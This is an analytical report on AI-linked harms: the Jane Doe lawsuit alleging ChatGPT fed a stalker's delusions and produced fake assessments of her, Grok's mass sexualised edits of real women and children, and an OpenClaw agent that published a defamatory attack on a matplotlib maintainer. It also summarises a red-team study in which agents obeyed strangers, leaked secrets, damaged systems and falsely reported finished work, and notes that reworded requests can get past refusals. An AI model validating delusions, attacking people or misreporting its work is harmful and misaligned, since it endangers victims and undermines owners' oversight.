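A San Francisco woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 April 2026. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), by her lawyers at Edelson PC, sets out her allegations about her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur who had used ChatGPT to talk through their break-up in 2024. Doe has not seen those conversations. Her lawyers acknowledge in a footnote that she relies on documents he sent her, his descriptions of his chats, emails he copied her on, and the changes she saw in him.

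By Doe's account, months of heavy use of ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, convinced the man that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea. The chatbot's replies praised his "remarkable breakthrough" and supported his belief that powerful people were watching him. When Doe urged him to see a mental health professional in July 2025, he answered that ChatGPT had already scored him as "a level 10 in sanity".

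He also had ChatGPT write dozens of reports about Doe in the style of a psychological assessment. One gave him an "integrity score" of 96% and her 26%. Another rated her under twelve headings, and several used an invented citation style that made them look more professional. He sent material like this to her family, friends, managers and clients. The reports seem to have had no honest purpose, since a chatbot cannot assess a woman's mental health from her former partner's complaints. OpenAI's policies prohibited harassment and scoring people on their personal traits.

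OpenAI had several opportunities to notice:

- On 28 August 2025 OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it classed as "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day.
- On 29 August OpenAI restored the account, apologised and told him that the deactivation had been a mistake.
- On 31 August he complained that he still lacked his paid subscription, and included a link to a report that named Doe. OpenAI's Trust and Safety Team answered with advice about logging in. He replied that this was "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers.
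- On 13 November Doe reported him by name as her stalker, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" the next day, and she heard nothing more.

The emails of 31 August and 13 November are the strongest part of her case against OpenAI, because they gave the company information about a particular victim. The weapons flag is harder to interpret because it had nothing to do with stalking, and OpenAI withdrew the ban without explaining what had triggered it.

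Her lawyers write that the account the reviewer restored contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But Doe knows those titles from a screenshot the man sent around 25 September, almost four weeks after the review, so the conversations may not have existed when OpenAI looked at the account. The suffocation title may also refer to his belief that mothers with sleep apnoea were starving their unborn babies of oxygen, rather than to a planned attack. His list of papers includes several on that subject. The violence list has no such obvious explanation, and an employee who saw that title after Doe's report in November should at least have opened the conversation.

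The threats worsened after Doe wrote to OpenAI. He left voicemails, and in one on 31 December he warned that she might not walk away with her "legs intact". The same day he sent her and her relatives a message about her disappearance. ChatGPT had converted the message into Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. On 6 January 2026 he texted to ask who was going to kill her.

Her lawyers list five threatening messages from after 13 November. The encoded message is the only one they say he used ChatGPT for, and any free online converter could have encoded it. Closing his account in November might therefore have stopped more reports, but probably not the threats. Warning the police might have done more to stop them.

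Police arrested him that month, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On 8 April the court ordered his release because the state had failed to transfer him there in time. Doe sued the next day.

OpenAI replied that it was reviewing her filing and had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts". According to Dupré's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*, the company had not agreed to her other requests, including one to preserve his conversations as evidence. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That temporary emergency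 order is the last confirmed step in the case, and it did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent. OpenAI also faces lawsuits over what it knew about users who later carried out shootings.

### Futurism's ten cases and the clinical reports

The technology news site Futurism reported in February 2026 that it had identified at least ten cases in which ChatGPT or another chatbot had fed a user's fixation on another person, and domestic abuse, harassment or stalking had followed. Futurism selected cases with both features, which would exclude a man who complained to ChatGPT about his former wife and then calmed down, so they don't show how often heavy chatbot use leads to stalking.

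Some accounts of the review overstate what it shows. C.A. Goldberg, a law firm investigating possible cases against AI companies, wrote that AI had "inspired" people to commit violence and stalking. The firm has long represented victims of online abuse, but it also has a financial interest in that interpretation.

The closest clinical evidence concerns delusions in general. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* quotes the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, who describes the effect as "a sort of echo chamber for one". He and his colleagues found three common themes: a revelation about the nature of reality, a belief that the AI is conscious or divine, and a romantic attachment to it. Morrin thinks these are old kinds of delusion that the chatbot's replies have shaped and reinforced. The themes do not include obsession with a former partner, so the findings are stronger evidence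 that chatbots reinforce delusions in general than that they do so in stalking cases.

A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent more than 300 hours in three weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. He came to believe that he had made groundbreaking discoveries and contacted government agencies about them. The commentary describes the chatbot as "an accelerant" rather than the origin of his illness. It also warns that patients may tell a chatbot things they hide from their doctors and families, so nobody notices the risk growing. Doe's former boyfriend wrote that he had found no one qualified to give an outside opinion, and he relied on ChatGPT's instead.

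### What could show that a chatbot made things worse

In her email to OpenAI, Doe claimed that ChatGPT had amplified the stalking by letting her former boyfriend produce far more material and by strengthening his delusions.

The claim about volume is fairly well supported. His own emails list pages of generated documents, and he told OpenAI, "I'm writing them so fast I don't even have time to read." Few people would write dozens of fake psychological reports with scores and tables by hand. He also sent the documents to many people who could testify about them, so they exist outside ChatGPT.

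The claim about delusions needs much better evidence, though tests show that chatbots have often agreed with deluded users. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT touts conspiracies, pretends to communicate with metaphysical entities*, a firm called Morpheus Systems gave GPT-4o prompts that suggested psychosis or other dangerous delusions, and it responded affirmatively in 68% of cases. *Research finds OpenAI’s free chatbot fails to identify risky behaviour* describes a later exercise in which a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist posed as mentally ill users of ChatGPT-5, which failed to challenge beliefs such as being able to walk through cars. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 and has released several newer models since, so these results do not describe its current products, but they make Doe's account of 2025 more believable.

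Researchers at Stanford (2026) studied transcripts of 19 real conversations. They concluded that chatbots amplified users' distorted beliefs by validating them uncritically, and that some users then took dangerous action. Unlike a victim's recollection, transcripts show what the user and the chatbot each contributed, but not what the same person would have done with a diary, an online forum or a sympathetic friend.

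In one email that Doe's lawyers quote, the man wrote that ChatGPT "used to tell me I was metabolically broken" and had changed its answer only after "thousands of hours" of his input. If he was right, the delusion came first and he kept pushing until ChatGPT agreed with him. That weakens the idea that ChatGPT gave him the belief, but it supports the idea that GPT-4o became less likely to contradict him over long use. According to Doe's lawyers, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

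Another problem is that a stalker's use of a chatbot may be coincidental. Suppose that a country has 100,000 stalkers, that 30% of them use a chatbot regularly, and that one in ten of those users discusses his victim with it. That would produce 3,000 cases even if no chatbot ever influenced anyone, and reporters could easily find ten of them. These figures are invented, but more than a billion people now use AI, so chatbots will often appear in stalkers' histories simply because so many people use them.

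Complete, timestamped chat logs would help more than further examples. Compared with the victim's record of calls and messages, they would show whether the chatbot introduced a new grievance, target or tactic that the man then acted on. If ChatGPT suggested gyms to Dadig before he had thought of them, that would be much stronger evidence of its influence than if it had only agreed when he asked about them.

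Periods without the chatbot could also help show whether the threats depended on it. The ban in August 2025 lasted about a day, which was too short to tell. OpenAI's suspension of the account in April 2026 was longer, but the man had just left custody, and he could have opened another account or used a different company's product. Doe's lawyer said he threatened her after his release. Threats that continue without a chatbot suggest that it is not necessary to them, although it might have made the obsession worse earlier.

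Researchers could also follow many people with similar illnesses or histories of stalking and compare those who use chatbots heavily with those who do not. They would have to measure the obsession before the heavy use began, because more obsessed people may use chatbots more. Assigning stalkers to a flattering chatbot would be unethical, but researchers could assign volunteers with an ordinary grievance against a former partner to a chatbot that either agrees with them or questions them, and then measure how angry they are and whether they want to contact the former partner.

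Without such evidence, the case that chatbots made the stalking worse is moderately good for Doe's former boyfriend, whose beliefs seem to have grown while GPT-4o agreed with him for months. The case is weak for Dadig, because nobody has confirmed his claims about ChatGPT. It hardly applies to Florence, who had been harassing women for about 15 years before he built his first chatbot.

A court may require less proof of causation than a scientist would. Doe's lawyers allege that ChatGPT was "a substantial factor" in the harassment, and they do not have to prove that it was the only cause. Much of the case will depend on the man's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI can read but Doe cannot.

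## Grok and the mass production of sexualised images of real people

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X when these events began. X users can give Grok a request by mentioning it in a post. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, large numbers of users had Grok edit photographs of real women and children to show them undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results as public replies, where the victims and their followers could see them. James Florence had used Photoshop and separate apps to make his images, but Grok's users needed only an account and a one-sentence request.

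### Why the images spread so quickly

By May 2025, users had found that Grok would remove women's clothes in pictures. The requests became a mass trend after xAI introduced one-click image editing in December, and they multiplied on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. Musk's posts probably do not fully explain the increase, since the trend had already started and news coverage drew attention to it.

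*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the four steps it used to take to make and spread such an image: finding a suitable tool, uploading a photograph of the target, generating the image in private, and posting it somewhere else. On X, a single public request did all of this. The photograph was often on the site already, and Grok posted the image publicly in its reply. Each reply probably also led more people to use the feature, because everyone who saw it learned that it worked.

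Grok's safeguards were weak. Its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms in the EU to assess the risks of their services every year. X had published three such assessments, none of which mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

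### How many images there were

Several groups counted the images in January. AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, published the first results on 5 January in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). Conger and colleagues at *The New York Times* used one AI model to find images containing women and another to pick out the sexual ones, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives the highest and most widely quoted estimate.

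| Count | Period | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, chosen at random | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3 million over 11 days |

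The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, extrapolated its total from a sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the center's figures: 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualised, and Grok had made about 4.6 million images in the period. That gives 3,002,712 sexualised images, or 190 a minute. For a random sample of this size, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 images.

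The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images. Scaling up from these gives about 23,000 images, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Those margins cover only sampling error. How the group classified the images matters much more. It relied partly on AI and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It also did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or try to establish consent, according to Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images*. The total could therefore include a woman who was wearing a bikini in the original, or one who asked for the edit herself. Requests of the second kind are probably rare. Of 1,526 requests from later in the winter that Fontana and colleagues examined, only 57 came from users who presented themselves as the person in the picture.

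The other counts support the general scale. If 53% of images showed people in minimal clothing and 81% of those people were women, then women in minimal clothing appeared in about 43% of images, close to the 41% that the *Times* reporters found. In a 24-hour count on 5 and 6 January, which Futurism (2026) also covered, the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour. Nine days at that rate would produce about 1.4 million. Grok almost certainly posted well over a million sexualised images, most of them of women, though nobody has counted how many of the people shown consented. The figure of three million depends on a broad definition of "sexualised".

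The Center's figure of 23,000 child images is the middle of an estimate, and it rests on the Center's judgement of whether a person in a sexualised image looked like a child, which is not a legal test. Vergnolle overstates the finding by writing that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. Even if he was right, that would not contradict the estimate, because a child in a sexual pose need not be naked.

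### What xAI did, and whether it worked

On 2 January French ministers reported the images to prosecutors. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that a post from Grok's account around then mentioned "lapses in safeguards" and said urgent repairs were under way. A post from the chatbot's account is poor evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing, though some readers took it for a confession by the company. Journalists who asked xAI for comment got an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported on 6 January that governments in several parts of the world had complained.

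X's first restriction, on 8 January, limited Grok's image replies to paying users. The number of images fell considerably, but Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still undress people, and everyone else could still use a separate editing button on X. Lawfare criticised Musk for charging for the feature instead of taking it offline until xAI had fixed it. Requiring payment makes users easier to trace, as with ElevenLabs' voice cloning in 2023, but it doesn't protect a woman whose picture a subscriber chooses.

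On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. This worked better, and about a week later the *Times* reporters found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis, although it still produced women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rule did not cover Grok's own app and website, and the app went on undressing people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted, and 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still public on 15 January.

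The best test of the restrictions on X came from Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. In just over 50,000 of these, Grok had made an image that the researchers could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of the conversations with retrievable images as containing a sexualised image of a real person that a user had explicitly requested. A human annotator reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, about 3% of those with retrievable images. The daily share was mostly in the low single digits but exceeded 6% on one day.

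The 65% and 3% figures are not directly comparable. The January figure included any sexualised image, whatever the user had typed, while the Delft team counted only images that complied with an explicit request. The total number of images had also fallen, which the percentages do not reflect. The restrictions clearly helped, but Grok was still producing these images every day two months after X had announced that it would stop.

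About four-fifths of the targets in the Delft sample appeared to be women, and 86% of the conversations were each about one person. Many targets were celebrities or people who make a living online. The study classed 23% of targets as private individuals, but that figure is rough because the AI model that assigned the categories agreed with human annotators only 52% of the time.

Later reports describe problems that remained outside those replies. In June *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), and guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. In September Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) reported a finding by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection that Grok still generated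 banned content. Accounts of that finding conflict, so it is weaker evidence than the Delft study.

### Undressing apps and images of violence

Websites that undress people in photographs existed for years before Grok produced such images. One of the best known, ClothOff, sells credits to users who upload pictures of women and girls. Its rules forbid images of minors, but users have made them anyway. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted about 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. It closed in May 2025. Its total is not directly comparable with Grok's millions of images, because a video takes more work than a still image. Oh's count allows a closer comparison. In the 24 hours she studied, Grok made 84 times as many sexualised images as the five largest deepfake sites combined.

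Sexual deepfakes had spread on X before. In January 2024 users posted AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, and one post reached more than 47 million views before its removal. Microsoft then changed its image generator, Designer, to prevent further abuse. The people who made those images had to move them from one company's product to another's, whereas xAI controlled both Grok and the platform where its images were published.

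The dedicated sites still exist. In a sample of X posts promoting undressing tools, some invited readers to see a neighbour without her clothes. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says X blocked his organisation's research into the problem. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated images still online. The rest include people whose portraits appeared next to a link to an undressing tool, and people named in search results for pages that may never have had any images.

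Some of the Grok images were violent. Users had it add blood and bruises to photographs of women, and Vergnolle writes that some pictures of children showed physical harm. Users also had it put women, including a Jewish Holocaust survivor, in bikinis with swastikas. A picture of a named woman with injuries can frighten her as much as a written threat, even if the person who requested it calls it a joke. Before Grok, sending her such a picture would have been a separate, deliberate act, but Grok published it as part of the same request. None of the January counts measured violent images separately, so their number is unknown.

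### Investigations, lawsuits and new laws

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia and the Philippines followed within a week. All three had restored access by 1 February, Malaysia after X announced new safety measures and the Philippines after xAI agreed to remove certain tools. These short blocks probably put more immediate pressure on the company than any of the formal investigations, most of which are ongoing.

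Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In February and March it tested X and Grok using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). In October it narrowed the case to X's duties concerning illegal content. Ofcom had not yet reached a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. British law gives Ofcom less power over standalone chatbots than over social networks, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains, and Grok's restrictions were loosest in its app.

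The European Commission opened its own investigation in late January under the Digital Services Act. The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle argued that the outcome would test the whole law, since images of child abuse are the most clearly illegal content. She thinks the Commission should rule that platforms must include built-in chatbots in their risk assessments. In France, investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, and Musk ignored a summons to appear on 20 April. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

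Victims have also gone to court. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over sexualised images made from her photographs, including one taken when she was a child. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, and so did the city of Baltimore, under consumer protection law. Jess Asato, a British Member of Parliament, began a case in June over fake images of herself. By July she was asking the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Clubic reported that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in its filing to go public.

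New laws came sooner than rulings under existing ones. In the week Ofcom opened its case, the British government said it would bring into force an offence of creating intimate images of people without their consent. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures to stop such images spreading. Rules in the United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, according to Shultz and colleagues, who criticise the EU for having no fixed deadline.

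The EU instead banned the tools. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers general-purpose products. Providers must include adequate technical safeguards, such as systems that detect abuse, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

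According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), the EU ban on images of adults covers a person's "intimate parts" and sexually explicit activity. Many of the January images showed women in bikinis, and some of those may not be covered. Canadian MPs addressed this gap by amending a criminal bill to include "nearly nude" images, although they rejected a proposal to add other sexualised or humiliating ones.

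Enforcement is a bigger problem. On 3 December, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing sites. One day is too short to judge a law, but such sites often operate from outside Europe. The Commission has therefore asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep undressing apps off their platforms, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026). US experience suggests that a law alone may not achieve much. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums where people made such images, which found no drop in activity after a new US law.

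### Whether the users or xAI are responsible

X's main defence has been to blame users. Its safety account said in January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The company has acted on this to some extent. Police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X, and in July xAI sued one of its users, according to Masnick and Bode of the technology blog Techdirt.

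This argument has some merit. Users who received a sexualised edit of a stranger's photograph had deliberately requested it, and they usually knew, or could easily have guessed, that the victim had not agreed. Image-editing software can produce the same pictures, and few people would hold its makers responsible for them. A company that tried to rule out every misuse would also have to refuse many legitimate edits, such as a swimwear shop's changes to its own catalogue.

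The comparison with uploading fails because a person who uploads an abusive image already has it, whereas Grok made a new image and published it from an account that xAI ran. The maker of an ordinary editing program does not see each picture or post it for the customer, but xAI's systems processed every request, so the company could have refused each one. The sharp fall in volume after 8 January, and Grok's refusal of most bikini requests after 14 January, show that xAI could have prevented much of the harm earlier. Plaintiffs also allege that xAI left out safeguards standard in the industry, but no court has ruled on that.

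Prosecuting users is also slow compared with how quickly Grok produced images. Irish police had 244 investigations open by early March, about half of them into child sexual abuse material. At the Center's estimated rate, Grok produced that many sexualised images in less than two minutes, whereas each investigation requires officers to identify a suspect and examine evidence.

Even if users are to blame, X is still responsible for acting against them. In the Delft sample, 839 users made the 1,526 confirmed images, and nine of those users made a fifth of the images. Some might have opened new accounts after a ban, but it should not have been hard for X to find nine persistent offenders who posted in public.

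## The AI agent that published an attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Shambaugh had turned down code that the agent offered to matplotlib. Users requested every sexualised image that Grok posted on X, but it is still uncertain whether anyone asked the agent to publish this attack.

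### How an OpenClaw agent works

Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model of the owner's choice to tools such as email, chat and a computer's command line. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. When an owner first starts OpenClaw, a short dialogue produces text files covering the agent's personality (SOUL.md), its working instructions and some facts about the owner. OpenClaw adds these files to the model's input at every turn. The agent can edit any of them, including its own instructions, so its behaviour may come to depend on text that no person wrote.

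Two OpenClaw features let an agent act without being sent a message. By default, OpenClaw prompts the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. It can also run tasks at set times.

Rathbun's anonymous operator relied heavily on scheduled tasks, according to a statement that Shambaugh published on his website, The Shamblog. The operator had the agent regularly check for mentions on GitHub, look for scientific software with bugs, submit fixes and answer comments. They also told it to blog often about this work so they could read the blog instead of getting messages.

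### From a code request to a personal attack

On 10 February 2026 Rathbun sent matplotlib a pull request, a proposed code change that a maintainer can accept or close. The change replaced one function with faster alternatives. Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, describes the work in a dry tone. The agent first replaced the function in all 52 places, and the project's automatic tests failed. It then cut the change to nine replacements, which passed. The post ended with a plan to wait for a review.

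Shambaugh closed the request that day. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he explains that matplotlib accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved, because its volunteers already had too many poor AI-written contributions to review. The project had also set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found the improvement, described the solution and measured the gain himself, which took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code from anyone.

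*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a second post on the agent's blog, describes what it did next. The agent looked up Shambaugh's record on GitHub and found at least seven accepted changes of the same kind. It then published a post of about 1,100 words that used these changes to accuse him of hypocrisy, because matplotlib had accepted his 25% speed-up but refused the agent's 36% one. It linked to the post in a comment under the closed request. By the agent's account, everything from the code submission to the public quarrel took two hours.

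The attack, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", claimed that Shambaugh had closed the request because he felt threatened by AI. It accused him of prejudice and of protecting "his little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet to argue that he was "better than this". Some of the evidence was real, because he had written similar improvements, and that probably made the invented motives more convincing. But the 36% speed-up that the agent counted as its own was the one Shambaugh had already found and measured.

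Other maintainers objected, and an apology appeared on the agent's blog on 11 February, the day of the attack. It began "I crossed a line", according to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026). The agent kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh reconstructed its activity from public GitHub data and reported in a later post on The Shamblog that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack about eight hours after it started.

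The operator came forward six days after the attack and called the project a "social experiment". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why they had left the agent running. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

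### How much harm the post did

Shambaugh described the attack as ineffectual, but by his estimate about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. Although this is only his impression, it suggests that the post could persuade people who had not read the original exchange.

The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* called the incident "agentic cyberbullying", whereas Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* objected to such language in its headline. A single rude post about a man's work on a charting library is minor compared with what James Florence did to his victims. Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared. He knew that the author was a program and not an obsessive who might come to his house, he had already removed his details from the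 databases that sell them, and he had time to write a long reply the same day. Someone who thought a human stranger had written the post might have been much more frightened.

The technology site Ars Technica then ran a story about the attack with quotations that Shambaugh had never written or said, and withdrew it after he complained. The editor-in-chief acknowledged that the quotations were fabricated, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh guesses that a chatbot could not open his website, which blocks AI programs, and made up plausible quotations instead. This failure was separate from the agent's attack and happened because a journalist did not check the text.

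A person could have researched Shambaugh and written the same post in an evening, but few people would do that to a stranger over a small change to a charting library. If nobody ordered the attack, the main difference the agent made was that the attack didn't require an angry person.

### Whether anyone ordered the attack

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator ordering or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person either wrote it while pretending to be an agent or prompted a model to write it in an ordinary chat. The table compares how well the main public evidence fits each explanation.

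| Evidence | Agent acting without an order | Agent acting on an order | Person posing as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity day and night for 59 hours | Fits well | Fits well | Very hard to do by hand |
| A neutral post about the same code the day before | Fits well | Fits well | Possible, with preparation |
| An apology the same day and no other known attacks | Fits well | Fits less well if the operator wanted trouble | Fits less well if the person wanted trouble |
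| Six days of silence from the operator | Fits if the operator was careless or curious | Fits well | Fits well |

The 59 hours of activity and the speed with which the long posts appeared are good evidence that a program was at work, but little evidence of whether the operator gave an order. An operator can send an agent one short message at any hour and leave the rest to it. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but noted that it would also be trivial to prompt one to do it.

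The operator had given the agent a standing instruction to blog about its dealings on GitHub, so it would probably have written something about a rejected request. That instruction alone does not explain why the post was hostile.

The published copy of SOUL.md offers a fairly simple explanation for that. It begins by calling the agent important and "a scientific programming God!" Later lines tell it to have strong opinions, "call things out", champion free speech and not "stand down" to humans or AI when it is right. The file also contains a rule against being "an asshole", but this did not prevent the attack. It has no order to retaliate and none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get round a model's safeguards, and Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary it was.

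It is less clear who wrote the file. Spelling mistakes in some lines suggest a person wrote them, while other lines read like a model's work. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added or changed, so the agent may have added them itself. OpenClaw's default version contains an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. The operator would still bear responsibility for lines the agent added, because an owner who lets a program rewrite its own instructions should check the changes.

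All of this depends on the file being genuine. The agent's blog carried a matching copy without the last few lines, but this is not independent confirmation, because the operator could also publish there.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out. They wrote that most of their messages were five to ten words long, and that when the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding sentences suggest that they left out a "not". They claim that after the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only that it "should act more professional".

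The agent's own comments do not quite match the operator's account. In one, the agent reported being told to "work out issues with maintainers" and not to waste effort arguing. Both versions put the correction after the attack, which supports the operator, but they differ on what the correction was. The comment is poor evidence either way, because the agent confused itself with its operator in it.

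The operator, who remains anonymous, also had good reason to play down their part. Someone launched a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun an hour or two after the story began to spread on a popular technology forum. The coin would give a dishonest operator a financial motive, but Shambaugh thinks it was probably launched by opportunists with no connection to the agent.

He argued early on that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post through their ordinary websites. One of his readers replied that a person could get one by asking for an emotional protest against discrimination instead of a "hit piece". If the reader is right, a model's safeguards might not have stopped the post, whether or not a person had asked for it.

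A combative instruction file and standing permission to reply to anyone most likely led the agent to publish the attack without a specific order. Shambaugh's 75% estimate seems reasonable, though it relies heavily on the word of someone nobody can question. The agent's full logs could settle the matter because they would show every message the operator sent in the hours before the post. If there was no order, the case is closer to negligence than to misuse in Marchal and colleagues' sense, which is also why it fits the Metaculus question on agent harm poorly.

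### OpenClaw agents under observation

Shapira and colleagues ran their own agents, so they had the kind of logs that outsiders lack in Rathbun's case. In February 2026 they set up six OpenClaw agents, four using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the researchers' personal files. The agents had email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service, and could run any command on their machines. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes making ordinary requests and sometimes trying to make them fail.

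The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, gave away sensitive information and damaged the systems they ran on. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Several reported that they had finished a job when they had not. The team also recorded agents sharing libellous material with one another, the study's closest parallel to the attack on Shambaugh.

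*Agents of Chaos* lists "uncontrolled resource consumption" among the failures in its abstract, and agents could waste effort even when nobody was trying to trick them. The researchers told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had specified when it should stop. The researchers needed several days to get the instruction right, and finally limited it to unread messages. An agent like this uses up its owner's computing budget and fills other people's inboxes, even though the owner's request was reasonable.

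The study can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because the participants were trying to cause them, there was no comparison group, and the set-up went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly. The study was meant only to show that the weaknesses exist, and one clear example of each is enough for that.

The agents in the study very rarely took the initiative. Even when told to act autonomously, they tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, and people started most of the agents' activity. If Rathbun behaved the same way, somebody probably gave it more direction than its operator admits.

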